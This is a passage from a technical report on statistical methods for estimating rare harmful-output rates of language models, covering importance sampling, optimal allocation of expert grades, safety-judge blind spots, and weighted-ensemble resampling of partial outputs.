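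### The limit of the normalised estimate

A more balanced proposal avoids these failures, but μ̃ still has the minimum relative error of about 2/√N mentioned earlier. The limit comes from the best proposal for μ̃, which in large samples gives each output a probability proportional to

p(x) · |h(x) − μ|.

For a harmful output, the second factor is 1 − μ. Harmful outputs have a total probability of μ under the target model, so their combined share of the best proposal is proportional to μ(1 − μ). Harmless outputs have a factor of μ and a total probability of 1 − μ, which gives the same product. The best proposal therefore produces harmful and harmless outputs equally often. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017) use this even split to derive the minimum error in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*.

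Under this proposal, every harmful output has the weight 2μ and every harmless one has the weight 2(1 − μ). The large-sample variance is the average of w²(h − μ)² divided by N:

Var(μ̃) ≈ (1/N) · [½ · (2μ)²(1 − μ)² + ½ · (2(1 − μ))²μ²] = 4μ²(1 − μ)²/N.

The relative standard error is 2(1 − μ)/√N, or about 2/√N for a rare harm. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) gives the general form of this limit. The mean squared error is at least 1/N times the square of the average distance between the measured quantity and its mean. For a harm verdict, that average distance is 2μ(1 − μ), which gives the same relative standard error.

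The next table compares the two weighted estimates at different hit rates, with 500 samples and equal weights within each group.

| Hit rate r | Relative error of μ̂ | Relative error of μ̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 8.9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 21% |

At low hit rates, μ̂ and μ̃ are almost equally accurate. Once the hit rate passes 0.5, μ̂ continues to improve while μ̃ gets worse. At a hit rate of 0.2, μ̂ is already as accurate as μ̃ can be with any proposal.

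An evaluator should therefore choose the estimate before tuning the proposal. The cross-entropy method used by Angell and colleagues favours proposals close to the ideal one for μ̂, so very successful tuning would make μ̃ unreliable. *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) notes that work on adaptive importance sampling almost always overlooks that the normalised estimate has its own optimal proposal.

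An example from electrical engineering shows how much this limit can matter. Owen and colleagues estimated the probability that random supply and demand would push at least one part of a power grid beyond its safe range. Their method first picks one of the possible failures at random, then draws grid conditions under which that failure occurs. For some events with a probability below 10⁻²², 10,000 samples gave a relative error of about 0.24%. A normalised estimate would need almost 700,000 samples to match this, even with the best possible proposal. A normalised estimate from their own samples would always be 1, because every sample contains the rare event.

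An evaluator who knows p only up to a constant factor cannot compute μ̂. This could happen if the deployed system redraws any output that a filter blocks, which raises the probabilities of the remaining outputs by an unknown factor. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, avoids the 2/√N limit by using two proposals, one for each side of the mean. For a harm verdict, his equation simplifies to

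estimated harm rate = a/(a + b),

where a is the average of wh over draws from the first proposal, and b is the average of w(1 − h) over draws from the second. The first proposal can concentrate on harmful outputs and the second on harmless ones, so both averages can in principle be almost free of error. When p is known exactly, a is simply μ̂, and the second proposal is unnecessary.

### What equally weighted sets are good for

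An equally weighted set can still be useful for purposes other than estimating the harm rate, such as showing people what typical harmful outputs look like. The evaluator can see typical outputs of all kinds by sampling from the target model, but typical harmful outputs are much harder to collect that way, and the proposal's harmful outputs may be in the wrong proportions.

The solution is to resample only the harmful outputs, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose that the 100 harmful outputs in the worked example consist of 90 vague answers with a weight of 0.0002 each and 10 detailed ones with a weight of 0.0032 each. The detailed answers account for 64% of the harmful weight, so the evaluator should expect about 64% of the target model's harmful answers to be detailed. Someone who reads all 100 outputs will instead conclude that detailed answers are rare. A resampled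 set of ten contains 6.4 detailed answers on average. SSP resampling is convenient here because it never selects an output more than once if its expected number of copies is below one.

Such a set should be much smaller than the sample it comes from. Douc and Moulines discuss sampling importance resampling, a method by the statistician Donald Rubin, for which Gelman and Rubin suggested drawing about 10 items from 1,000. They prove that when the number of copies m is a vanishing fraction of the sample size N, the copies behave like independent draws from the target distribution. For multinomial resampling, the variance of an average over the copies is approximately

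(1/m) · [variance under the target + (m/N) · s²],

where s² is N times the variance of the weighted average. If an evaluator draws 10 of 100 harmful outputs, and their weights have a relative spread of 1 and are unrelated to the property of interest, the variance is about 20% higher than for ten independent harmful outputs from the target model. This does not make a small set more accurate. Douc and colleagues warn against reading too much into the effect, in which the earlier sampling error seems to disappear because the small set has so much error of its own.

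Resampling cannot add outputs that were never drawn, so the original sample must already contain the important kinds of harmful output. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that the sample size needed to estimate a rare event's probability is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the proposal and the target distribution restricted to the event. A divergence of 5 requires a sample of about 150, and a divergence of 10 about 22,000. This rule is reliable only if the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average. For the proposal described earlier that neglects half of the harm, the rule gives a sample size of about 50, yet 78% of samples of 500 outputs contain none of the neglected kind.

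Equally weighted sets are also useful for software that does not accept weights, such as some programs that group texts. The evaluator can resample the harmful outputs, run the program on the copies, and still estimate the harm rate with μ̂ from the original sample. Drawing many copies reduces the resampling noise, but the program may treat repeated outputs as independent evidence. If it does, and it receives 10,000 copies drawn from 100 outputs, it will report standard errors at least ten times too small. If the program trains a classifier, copies of the same output can end up in both the training and test data, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. The evaluator can prevent this by dividing the original outputs into training and test sets before resampling each set.

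## Choosing which outputs to grade

When every output already has a verdict, resampling only adds error. But reliable verdicts are often the most expensive part of an evaluation. An evaluator might be able to generate, weight and automatically score 10,000 outputs, but afford to have experts read only 200 of them. Equal-weight resampling would select almost only harmless outputs, because they hold nearly all the weight. If an output's chance of selection also depends on its automatic score, the 200 expert verdicts can be far more informative.

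### Two-phase sampling

Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. In the first phase, researchers take a cheap measurement of everything in a sample. In the second, they use the results to choose a subset for a more expensive measurement. *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) applies the design to medical studies.

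For a harm rate, the first phase gives every output a weight and a cheap harm score, perhaps from a small classifier. In the second phase, an expensive judge grades m of the N outputs. If output i has a chance aᵢ of selection, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ wᵢhᵢ/aᵢ, with the sum running over the graded outputs only.

An output with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times because it also represents similar outputs that nobody graded. Averaged over all possible selections, the estimate equals μ̂, the estimate from grading everything, as long as every output that might be harmful has some chance of selection. The total variance is the variance of μ̂ plus the variance added by grading only some of the outputs. The evaluator controls this added variance by setting the selection chances.

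Angell and colleagues have a language model grade every output, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. In a two-phase design, the model's grades could serve as the first-phase scores, and people would then grade a sample of the outputs. The estimate would then contain the people's errors instead of the model's.

### The optimal allocation

Suppose the evaluator groups the outputs by score. Group k holds a share Vₖ of the total weight, and harmful outputs make up a share sₖ of the group's weight. The evaluator grades nₖ outputs from the group, drawn in proportion to their weights, and finds that a share h̄ₖ of them is harmful. The estimated harmful share of the total weight is Σ Vₖh̄ₖ. Multiplying it by the average weight of all N outputs gives an estimate of μ, as in the previous section.

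Each verdict in group k has variance sₖ(1 − sₖ), so the grading adds the variance

Σ Vₖ²sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ.

One more grade in group k lowers its term by about Vₖ²sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ². If this gain were larger in one group than in another, moving a grade to that group would lower the total. At the optimum the gains are therefore equal, which means that

nₖ is proportional to Vₖ√(sₖ(1 − sₖ)).

The variance is then (1/m) · (Σ Vₖ√(sₖ(1 − sₖ)))². Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. For a single output, it makes the chance of selection proportional to

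w√(s(1 − s)),

where s is the predicted chance that the output is harmful. If the formula gives some outputs a chance above one, the evaluator grades them all and divides the remaining grades among the others.

The factor √(s(1 − s)) is the standard deviation of the verdict. It is largest when an output is as likely to be harmful as not, and zero when the verdict is certain. For small s, it is close to √s. So if two outputs have equal weights and one's predicted chance of harm is 100 times lower, that output is about a tenth as likely to be selected.

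### An example with 200 grades

An evaluator has 10,000 outputs, divided into three groups by score, and can grade 200 of them. The outputs within each group have equal weights, and the scores correctly predict the share of harmful outputs in each group.

| Score group | Share of the weight | Harmful share of the group's weight | Share of all harmful weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.0001 | 5.5% |
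| Middle | 0.9% | 0.1 | 50% |
| High | 0.1% | 0.8 | 44% |

The harmful share of the total weight, H, is 0.0018. The next table compares five ways to allocate the 200 grades. The comparison leaves out the error in the groups' shares of the weight, which depends on all 10,000 outputs.

| Selection | Low | Middle | High | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By weight, multinomial resampling | 198 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 167% |
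| By weight, sorted stratified resampling | 198 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 150% |
| By weight times s | 11 | 100 | 89 | 167% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 67 | 67 | 66 | 70% |
| By weight times √(s(1 − s)) | 152 | 42 | 6 | 51% |

With multinomial resampling, no harmful output is graded in about 70% of runs, so the estimated harm rate is zero. The middle and high groups contain nearly 95% of the harmful weight but receive only two grades on average. Sorting the outputs by score makes that number exactly two. One grade always goes to the middle group, and the other goes to the high group only one time in five. Two grades are still too few to measure the harm in these groups, so the error falls only to 150%.

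Optimal allocation spends 48 grades on the middle and high groups. The 200 grades are then worth about 2,100 grades selected by multinomial resampling.

The low group still gets 152 grades, although almost everything in it is harmless. Its verdicts have a standard deviation 40 times smaller than the high group's, but the low group holds 990 times as much weight. With 152 grades, a single harmful verdict in the low group adds 0.0065 to the estimate, which is 3.6 times the true harm rate, and with fewer grades it would add more.

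Most runs are more accurate than the 51% error suggests. In 98.5% of runs, the experts find no harm in the low group, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 25% and is 5.5% too low on average. In the other 1.5%, the estimate is several times too high. These few runs are the main reason the low group contributes about three quarters of the variance.

### Why grading the likeliest harm is not enough

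Selecting outputs in proportion to weight times s concentrates grading where harm is most likely, which can make the estimate less accurate. In the example, this rule finds about 81 harmful outputs, compared with about nine under optimal allocation, but its error is more than three times as large. It leaves only 11 grades for the low group, which holds 99% of the weight, so a single harmful verdict there adds 50 times the true harm rate to the estimate.

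The error of 167% is exactly the same as with multinomial resampling by weight, and this is no coincidence. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that a share s of the weight at each score s is harmful, selection by weight times s gives group k the number of grades nₖ = mVₖsₖ/H. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

(H/m) · Σ Vₖ(1 − sₖ) = H(1 − H)/m,

which is the multinomial variance, whatever the groups.

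Sorting by s cannot improve this rule. Each draw picks output i with probability Wᵢsᵢ/H, where Wᵢ is its normalised weight. Dividing its contribution Wᵢhᵢ by that probability gives

H · hᵢ/sᵢ.

The average verdict among outputs with score s is s, so the expected value of the draw is H whatever the score. Every slice of the sorted line therefore has the same expected value, which is why stratified resampling has no advantage over multinomial resampling here.

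Under the optimal rule, the expected value of a draw is proportional to √(s/(1 − s)), which rises with s, so sorting by s helps. The evaluator can give each output a segment of length w√(s(1 − s)) instead of w, sort the segments by s, draw one point in each of m equal slices, and divide each verdict by its output's chance of selection. In the example, the error is 54% with independent draws and 51% with sorted stratified draws. Nearly all the improvement over equal-weight resampling comes from changing the segment lengths.

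### Using the scores in the estimate

The scores can also enter the estimate itself:

(1/N) Σ wᵢsᵢ over all outputs + (1/N) Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − sᵢ)/aᵢ over the graded outputs.

The first sum is the harm rate according to the scores, and the second corrects it using the scores' errors on the graded outputs. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference. If the evaluator finalizes the scores before grading, the estimate is unbiased even when the scores are badly wrong, although bad scores can make it noisier. For calibrated scores, the average of (h − s)² is s(1 − s), so selection by w√(s(1 − s)) is again optimal, now without groups.

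The correction adds little if the evaluator already samples within score groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the two uses of scores on four collections of language-model outputs that people had already judged in full. With ten score groups, the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Correction helps more when the scores were not used to choose the sample, for example when experts graded a random selection before any scores existed.

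*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) derives the same kind of rule for choosing individual items, with the chance of selection proportional to the root mean squared error of the prediction. For yes-or-no labels, however, its experiments use a simpler measure of uncertainty, 2 · min(s, 1 − s), which for small s is proportional to s instead of √s. An evaluator estimating rare harm needs the square root, because using the simpler measure in the 200-grade example would give the groups 17, 150 and 33 grades and an error of about 136%.

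### Evidence from model evaluation

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that classifies images, on many benchmark tasks. They divided each task's images into ten groups by a score s, the predicted chance of a correct answer. Compared with random sampling, labelling images in proportion to group size reduced the mean squared error about tenfold on some tasks and not at all on others, but never increased it. Neyman allocation based on √(s(1 − s)) sometimes did worse than random sampling, but consistently did at least as well when the scores came from a stronger model and the researchers had calibrated them.

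Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend allocating grades in proportion to group size by default, and so do Liu, Zou and colleagues. If a model's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% across groups, √(s(1 − s)) only ranges from 0.5 to 0.22, so proportional allocation is close to optimal. It would work poorly for rare harm. In the 200-grade example, √(s(1 − s)) ranges from 0.01 to 0.4, and allocation in proportion to weight produced the 150% error.

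Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined score groups with prediction-powered correction in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. In one test, they used 2,727 summaries with human ratings to estimate how often a language model's summaries were fully supported by the source document. With ten score groups and an allocation based on the automatic rater's confidence, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings without automatic scores. Their guarantee for these intervals holds only for large samples, so the intervals may be unreliable for rare harms, where a group may have hundreds of grades and no harmful verdicts.

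Zrnic and Candès tested their method on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, using a model that predicted people's answers from their backgrounds. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging, they needed over 85% fewer answers than a survey without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than one that used the same predictions and chose people at random, so most of the saving came from the predictions. In the 200-grade example, optimal selection helps more than the predictions do. Adding the predictions to selection by weight reduces the error from 167% to 129%, and optimal selection then reduces it to 51%.

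Fewer studies have directly tested rarer outcomes. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated the error rates of deployed classifiers in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They gave each group labels in proportion to its size, but favoured items with high uncertainty scores within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 0.99% of images, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about nine times lower than random sampling. Grouping alone gave no improvement. On a smaller set of digits with a 3.78% error rate, selecting by score without groups gave a 3.4-fold gain, compared with 2.2-fold for the combination.

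*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports a median 32% reduction in estimation error compared with random labelling, across four datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels. The gain is much larger in the 200-grade example, where the scores are correct and the groups differ far more.

### Measuring harmful content on platforms

Social media companies face almost the same problem when they measure prevalence, which Facebook (2019) defines as the percentage of content views that go to content violating its rules. Each post counts in proportion to its views, so the number of views serves as the importance weight. Violations are also rare, and human review is expensive.

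*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples views every day, favouring content with many views and a high predicted risk. A multimodal language model labels the sample, and the estimate corrects for unequal selection chances. The platform can use one sample to estimate prevalence separately by country, age of content and other categories. An evaluator could similarly estimate a rate for each kind of harm, although a sample designed for the overall rate may contain few graded outputs for some kinds.

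Some chosen items may never receive a grade. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) discusses a video platform whose reviewers start with the videos a classifier scores as most likely to be bad. If the reviewers run out of time, the missing verdicts mostly belong to low-scoring videos, and the usual weighted estimate is biased. The post recommends averaging the verdicts within each score group and weighting the groups by their known shares. This removes the bias if, among videos with the same score, bad ones are no more likely than good ones to lack a verdict. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by giving graders the outputs in random order.

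### Overconfident scores

The optimal allocation depends on each output's predicted chance of harm, so errors in these scores can lead to grading the wrong outputs. If every score is ten times too high but still small, the allocation hardly changes, because the common factor cancels. Errors that affect only some outputs distort the allocation more, especially when they put a score far too close to zero or one.

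Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this effect on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. They used 250 human verdicts per system to estimate how often its cited evidence supported its answers. Compared with allocation in proportion to group size, allocation by predicted uncertainty lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the top group's scores were almost one, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. Allocation by predicted uncertainty had cut the number of verdicts for that group from 25 to five.

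Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of the 27 configurations tested, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20, usually by moving the allocation closer to proportional.

For a rare harm, the worst mistakes are likely to be among the low scores. Suppose the scores in the 200-grade example put the low group's harmful share at one in a million, when it is really one in 10,000. The low group then gets 48 grades instead of 152, and the error rises from 51% to 80%. If the scores put that share at zero, the group gets no grades, so the estimate misses all the harm in 99% of the weight and the grading cannot reveal the mistake.

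Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing their rule with uniform selection, so that every item keeps a minimum chance of being selected. When the weights are unequal, an evaluator should instead mix in selection proportional to weight. If half of the grades are chosen this way, no verdict can add more than 2/m to the estimated harmful share. In the example, this reduces the error from 80% to 53% when the scores are overconfident, and raises it only from 51% to 54% when they are correct.

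*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) uses the data to set the balance between the two kinds of selection. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested an adaptation of this method on the 19 question-answering systems. The adaptation beat a version of itself that used uniform selection on 18 of them, but it beat simple proportional sampling within score groups on only four. Comparing a complicated method only with uniform selection can therefore make it look better than it is.

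### Harm that automatic judges miss

Recent tests of safety judges suggest that confident mistakes about harmful outputs are common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. They followed the common money-saving practice of accepting the cheap judge's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. On responses that people had already labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones (11.2%) as safe, but never confidently flagged a harmless one.

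This procedure gives confidently passed outputs no chance of selection. If an evaluator used it to choose outputs for expert grading, the experts would never see the harmful outputs in that group, however many uncertain outputs they read.

A second automatic judge only partly solves this problem. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of the 30 harmful outputs that Jev confidently missed. If the two judges' errors had been independent, they would have shared about three misses. Lee and colleagues also grouped responses from models trained with automatic judges by two judges' verdicts, then had two people label 200 responses sampled from those groups. The labelers found ten harmful responses that the main judge had confidently passed. None of the language-model judges tested on these ten, including frontier models, caught more than one.

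Disagreement between judges is still a useful score. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic judges on 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. All eight agreed on 928 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that people labelled as successful attacks. A sampling plan could give disputed outputs a high chance of selection and the rest a smaller one. Judges share blind spots, so their agreement does not justify setting the smaller chance to zero.

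### Pilot grading

An evaluator without trustworthy scores might first grade a small pilot sample and use it to allocate the remaining grades. When harm is rare, the pilot provides little information about the group where it is most needed. In the 200-grade example, a pilot of 40 outputs selected by weight has a 99.6% chance of finding no harm in the low group. The group's estimated variance is then zero, and if the allocation rule uses that estimate without adjustment, the group receives no more grades.

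*TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a way to account for this uncertainty. Before assigning each new grade, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every group, based on the verdicts so far. A group with few grades has a wide range of plausible variances, so it sometimes draws a high one and receives more grades. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that, in the tests of TS-Neyman, rules that relied only on the estimated variances had severe failures after a pilot with few grades.

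Reusing the pilot verdicts in the final estimate can also bias it downward. If the pilot happens to find a harmful output in a group where harm is rare, the rule gives that group many more grades, which dilute the unusual result. If the pilot finds no harmful outputs, the group gets few further grades and its estimate stays near zero. High pilot estimates therefore get corrected more than low ones.

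Liu, Zou and colleagues found biases of up to 1.83 percentage points when they learned the allocation from a pilot and averaged all the verdicts in each group. For all 19 question-answering systems, this gave a higher mean squared error than an allocation based on the automatic scores alone. Averaging the learned and score-based allocations gave a lower error than the score-based one for 17 of the systems, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of runs.

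The bias disappears if the evaluator counts the pilot verdicts only for the pilot outputs and estimates the rest of each group from the later grades. With learned allocations, however, this unbiased estimate had a larger mean squared error than proportional sampling for all 19 systems. Calibrating the scores with grades from earlier evaluations is safer, because the evaluator can then set every output's chance of selection before the new grading begins.

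## Resampling partly written outputs

Copies of a partly written output can still end differently, unlike copies of a finished one. Resampling during generation can therefore help by moving computation from openings that are unlikely to end in harm to openings that are more likely to. How much it helps depends mainly on how well the evaluator can recognise which openings are likely to end in harm, and less on the resampling scheme.

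### The prefix value

Before the first token, the prefix value ψ (the chance that the target model's completion will be harmful) equals the harm rate μ. For a finished output, it equals the verdict, 0 or 1. In between, it is an average over the next token:

ψ(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) · ψ(prefix + token).

Yang and colleagues note that calculating ψ exactly requires going through every possible continuation, about 10⁴⁷ of them for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small. It would also make sampling unnecessary, because the value of the empty prefix is μ. Practical methods use a rough substitute for ψ and correct for its errors.

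An evaluator who samples from an altered model also has a running importance weight for each partial output, p(prefix)/q(prefix). When resampling to estimate a harm rate, the number of copies of each partial output has to depend on both this weight and the prefix value. An ordinary particle filter resamples in proportion to the weight alone. Openings likely to lead to harm have small weights, as finished harmful outputs do, so this would drop most of them and roughly restore the target model's own mix of openings.

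When only one stretch of text remains and the target model writes it, the best number of copies of a prefix with weight w is proportional to w√(ψ(1 − ψ)). If the prefix gets n copies, each with weight w/n, their completions add a variance of w²ψ(1 − ψ)/n. This has the same form as the variance from grading a sample of outputs, so the same allocation rule applies.

### Learned guides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a model, called a "twist function", to estimate the expected final score of a partial output. If the final score is the harm verdict, the ideal twist function is the prefix value. Earlier particle methods for language models judged a prefix by its tokens so far, or by looking a few tokens ahead, which helps little when the score depends on the finished text, as a harm verdict does.

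The estimate works as follows. Let g be the guide's value for a prefix, with g = 1 at the start and g = h at the end. The target model writes up to the next pause, and each partial output gets the factor

g(new prefix)/g(old prefix).

At each pause, the algorithm averages these factors over all the partial outputs, resamples the outputs in proportion to their factors, and continues. The estimated harm rate is the product of the averages.

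*Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to rare events in random processes, notes that any positive guide keeps the estimate unbiased. Multiplying the guide by a constant at one pause has no effect, because the constant cancels at the next pause. The guide therefore only needs to get the relative values of prefixes right. But if it gives zero to a prefix that could still turn harmful, the estimate will be too low on average.

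*Foresight* uses a classifier only to guide resampling, which avoids two problems with using the classifier's output directly as an estimate of the rare event's probability. That estimate would be biased whenever the classifier was miscalibrated, and it would have no error bar.

A guide can also change what the model writes. The sampler can multiply each token's probability by the guide's value for the resulting prefix. If the guide is exact, this samples from the ideal proposal one token at a time, producing only harmful outputs, in proportion to their probabilities under the original model.

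Training a guide for a rare harm is difficult, however, because Zhao and colleagues' training needs examples of the event, as Yang and colleagues observe. Yang and colleagues tried a version without training, which sampled 20 short continuations of each prefix, looked two tokens ahead, and averaged the log-probability of the target token. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated resampling had concentrated the partial outputs on a few high-scoring prefixes. The short look-ahead may also have been a poor guide, so this result does not rule out that a well-trained guide could help.

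### Weighted ensemble

Liu and colleagues use neither an altered model nor a trained guide. They had previously developed an adaptive multilevel form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which they class with the methods that need a proposal. Their newer method, weighted ensemble, comes from physics, where researchers introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. It keeps N partial outputs, called walkers, and works in six steps:

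1. Start N walkers with no text, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every walker to the next checkpoint. The weights do not change.
3. Group the walkers into bins, using some feature that may indicate how likely they are to end in harm.
4. Divide N places among the occupied bins, with at least one place for each.
5. In a bin with total weight W_b and n_b places, draw n_b walkers with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each copy the weight W_b/n_b.
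6. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are finished, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues gave every occupied bin about the same number of places. Suppose there are two bins and 500 walkers, and one bin contains five walkers with 1% of the total weight. That bin gets 250 places, and each copy in it has a weight of 0.00004. The bin still represents 1% of the target model's outputs, but with 50 times as many walkers.

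The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. The proof tracks the total Σ wψ over all walkers, which is the harm rate that the current set represents. At the start, this total is μ. Extending the text does not change the total's expected value, because a prefix's value is the average value of its possible continuations. Resampling does not change it either, because a walker of weight w gets n_b·w/W_b copies on average, each of weight W_b/n_b, so the expected total weight of its copies is w. At the end, every ψ is a verdict, so the total is the estimate. The evaluator can choose the bins and places after seeing the current texts, as long as the choice uses nothing from later checkpoints.

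Each step adds its own variance, and Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the final estimate is the expected value of

Σ w²U (over walkers, for every stretch of writing) + Σ W_b²V_b/n_b (over bins, for every resampling step).

The propagation term U is the variance that the next stretch of writing will cause in a walker's prefix value. The resampling term V_b is the weighted variance of the prefix values within bin b. Good bins reduce V_b by grouping walkers with similar values. They also reduce the sum of the U terms by placing more walkers in the parts of the distribution where the outcome is still uncertain.

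For large N and fixed bins, the variance is σ²/N. If bin b holds a share π_b of the target model's prefixes and gets a share α_b of the places, it contributes (π_b²/α_b)(U_b + V_b) to σ², where U_b is the average of U in the bin. The first stretch of writing also adds its own U to σ². The gain over plain sampling is μ(1 − μ)/σ², so a gain of 2 means plain sampling needs twice as many samples for the same precision. Liu and colleagues form some bins in their experiments by clustering the walkers themselves, so the formula is only approximate in those cases.

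### An example with one checkpoint

In this example, a prompt has a harm rate of 0.0001 and a single checkpoint early in the answer. By that checkpoint, 1% of the target model's outputs have begun to comply with the request. Their prefix value is 0.0095, and they account for 95% of the harm. The other 99% have a prefix value of about 0.000005. The table gives the three parts of σ² in millionths.

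| Bins and places | Writing before the checkpoint | Resampling (V) | Writing after the checkpoint (U) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.9 | 0 | 99.1 | 1 |
| Two random bins, equal places | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.99 |
| Rough bins, equal places | 0.9 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 3.6 |
| Exact bins, equal places | 0.9 | 0 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Exact bins, best allocation | 0.9 | 0 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Exact bins, places proportional to weight times ψ | 0.9 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.99 |

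The rough bins more than triple the efficiency, even though they put all the complying outputs in one bin with nine times as many others. Assigning outputs to bins at random only adds noise.

The last row shows a weakness of guided resampling when the unmodified target model writes the continuations. Resampling by weight times prefix value gives 95% of the places to complying outputs, which leaves only 25 of 500 walkers to represent the other 99% of the weight. If one of those 25 is harmful, it adds almost 400 times the true harm rate to the estimate. The same rule failed for grading for the same reason. The best allocation gives complying outputs only 30% of the places. A guide that also alters the next-token probabilities can avoid this problem, as can further checkpoints if harm develops gradually.

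For any set of bins, Liu and colleagues derive the best allocation, which is proportional to π_b√(U_b + V_b). They also prove that dividing bins more finely never increases the variance under this rule, though it can when every bin gets the same number of places. For example, if the evaluator splits the non-complying outputs in the example into 99 equal bins, every bin has 1% of the weight and gets 1% of the places, so the gain disappears.

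Even with exact bins and equal places, 500 walkers still give a relative error of 159%, compared with 447% for plain sampling. On average, only five of the 500 walkers have begun to comply by the checkpoint, and chance variation in that number causes an error of 42% that no later step can remove. A proposal with a hit rate of 0.2 and moderately uneven weights had an error of 13% with the same number of samples. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by sampling from an altered model and resampling its partial outputs according to both weight and prefix value.

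### What stratified resampling could remove

Step 5 uses independent draws, which amounts to multinomial resampling within each bin. An evaluator could use stratified resampling within each bin instead. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the proof uses only the expected number of copies.

The ideal sort key is the prefix value, because resampling disturbs the total Σ wψ. With an exact key, bin b's resampling variance falls from W_b²V_b/n_b to at most W_b²/(4n_b²) times the squared range of prefix values in the bin. As with finished outputs, a poor key does not increase the variance at that step.

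Sorting does not change the U term of the next stretch, because that variance comes from text the model has not yet written, and each prefix gets the same expected number of copies under either scheme.

The benefit therefore depends on how large V is compared with U. When one stretch of writing remains, U_b + V_b is the total variance of the verdict within the bin, and V_b's share of it is at most the highest prefix value in the bin. In the example, the highest value is 0.0095, so V makes up less than 1% of the variance. Removing V from the rough bins would raise the gain only from 3.55 to 3.57.

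V matters more at late checkpoints, where the text so far largely determines the outcome. Suppose that 0.0125% of the prefixes have a value of 0.8 and the rest have a value of zero. The harm rate is again 0.0001, but multinomial resampling in random bins now adds 80% to the variance of plain sampling. Stratified resampling avoids nearly all of this added variance, even without sorting, because it leaves a bin of equally weighted walkers unchanged if their number stays the same. Evaluators who resample often or late therefore have more reason to switch from multinomial to stratified resampling.

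An evaluator who wants to sort still needs an estimate of ψ. After a run, Liu and colleagues estimate a walker's prefix value by summing the final weights of its harmful descendants and dividing by the walker's own weight. The estimate is unbiased, and estimates from a pilot run could help train a sort key, but most of them will be zero when the harm is rare. In their plot of the variance from each checkpoint, which combines U and V, random bins have a value of zero, probably because most of those runs found no harmful output.

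### Tests on stories and harmful requests

The judge's score for the partial text is the obvious feature for forming bins, but it reflects the harm already written, and early in an answer there may be none. Liu and colleagues therefore also use the model's internal representations, which may reveal more about how the text will continue. Their hybrid version clusters walkers by these representations at the early checkpoints and switches to the judge's score later.

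The first test of the method used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a toxicity classifier to judge the output. It compared the method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. In one prompt, a girl tries to open a huge old cabinet. The reference rate of toxic endings was 0.0000124, estimated from about a million plain samples. Each method had 14,336 samples per run, and the results come from 40 runs.

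Liu and colleagues report gains only for their own method, but the gains for the other methods can be calculated from the reported spreads. Plain sampling would have a standard deviation of √(0.0000124/14,336), or about 0.000029.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimates | Gain over plain sampling | Runs that found no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 0.000029 | 1 | 84% |
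| Steered proposal | 0.000037 | 0.63 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.000043 | 0.47 | 12.5% |
| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid bins | 0.000020 | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 0.000048 | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 0.000070 | 0.18 | 91.2% |

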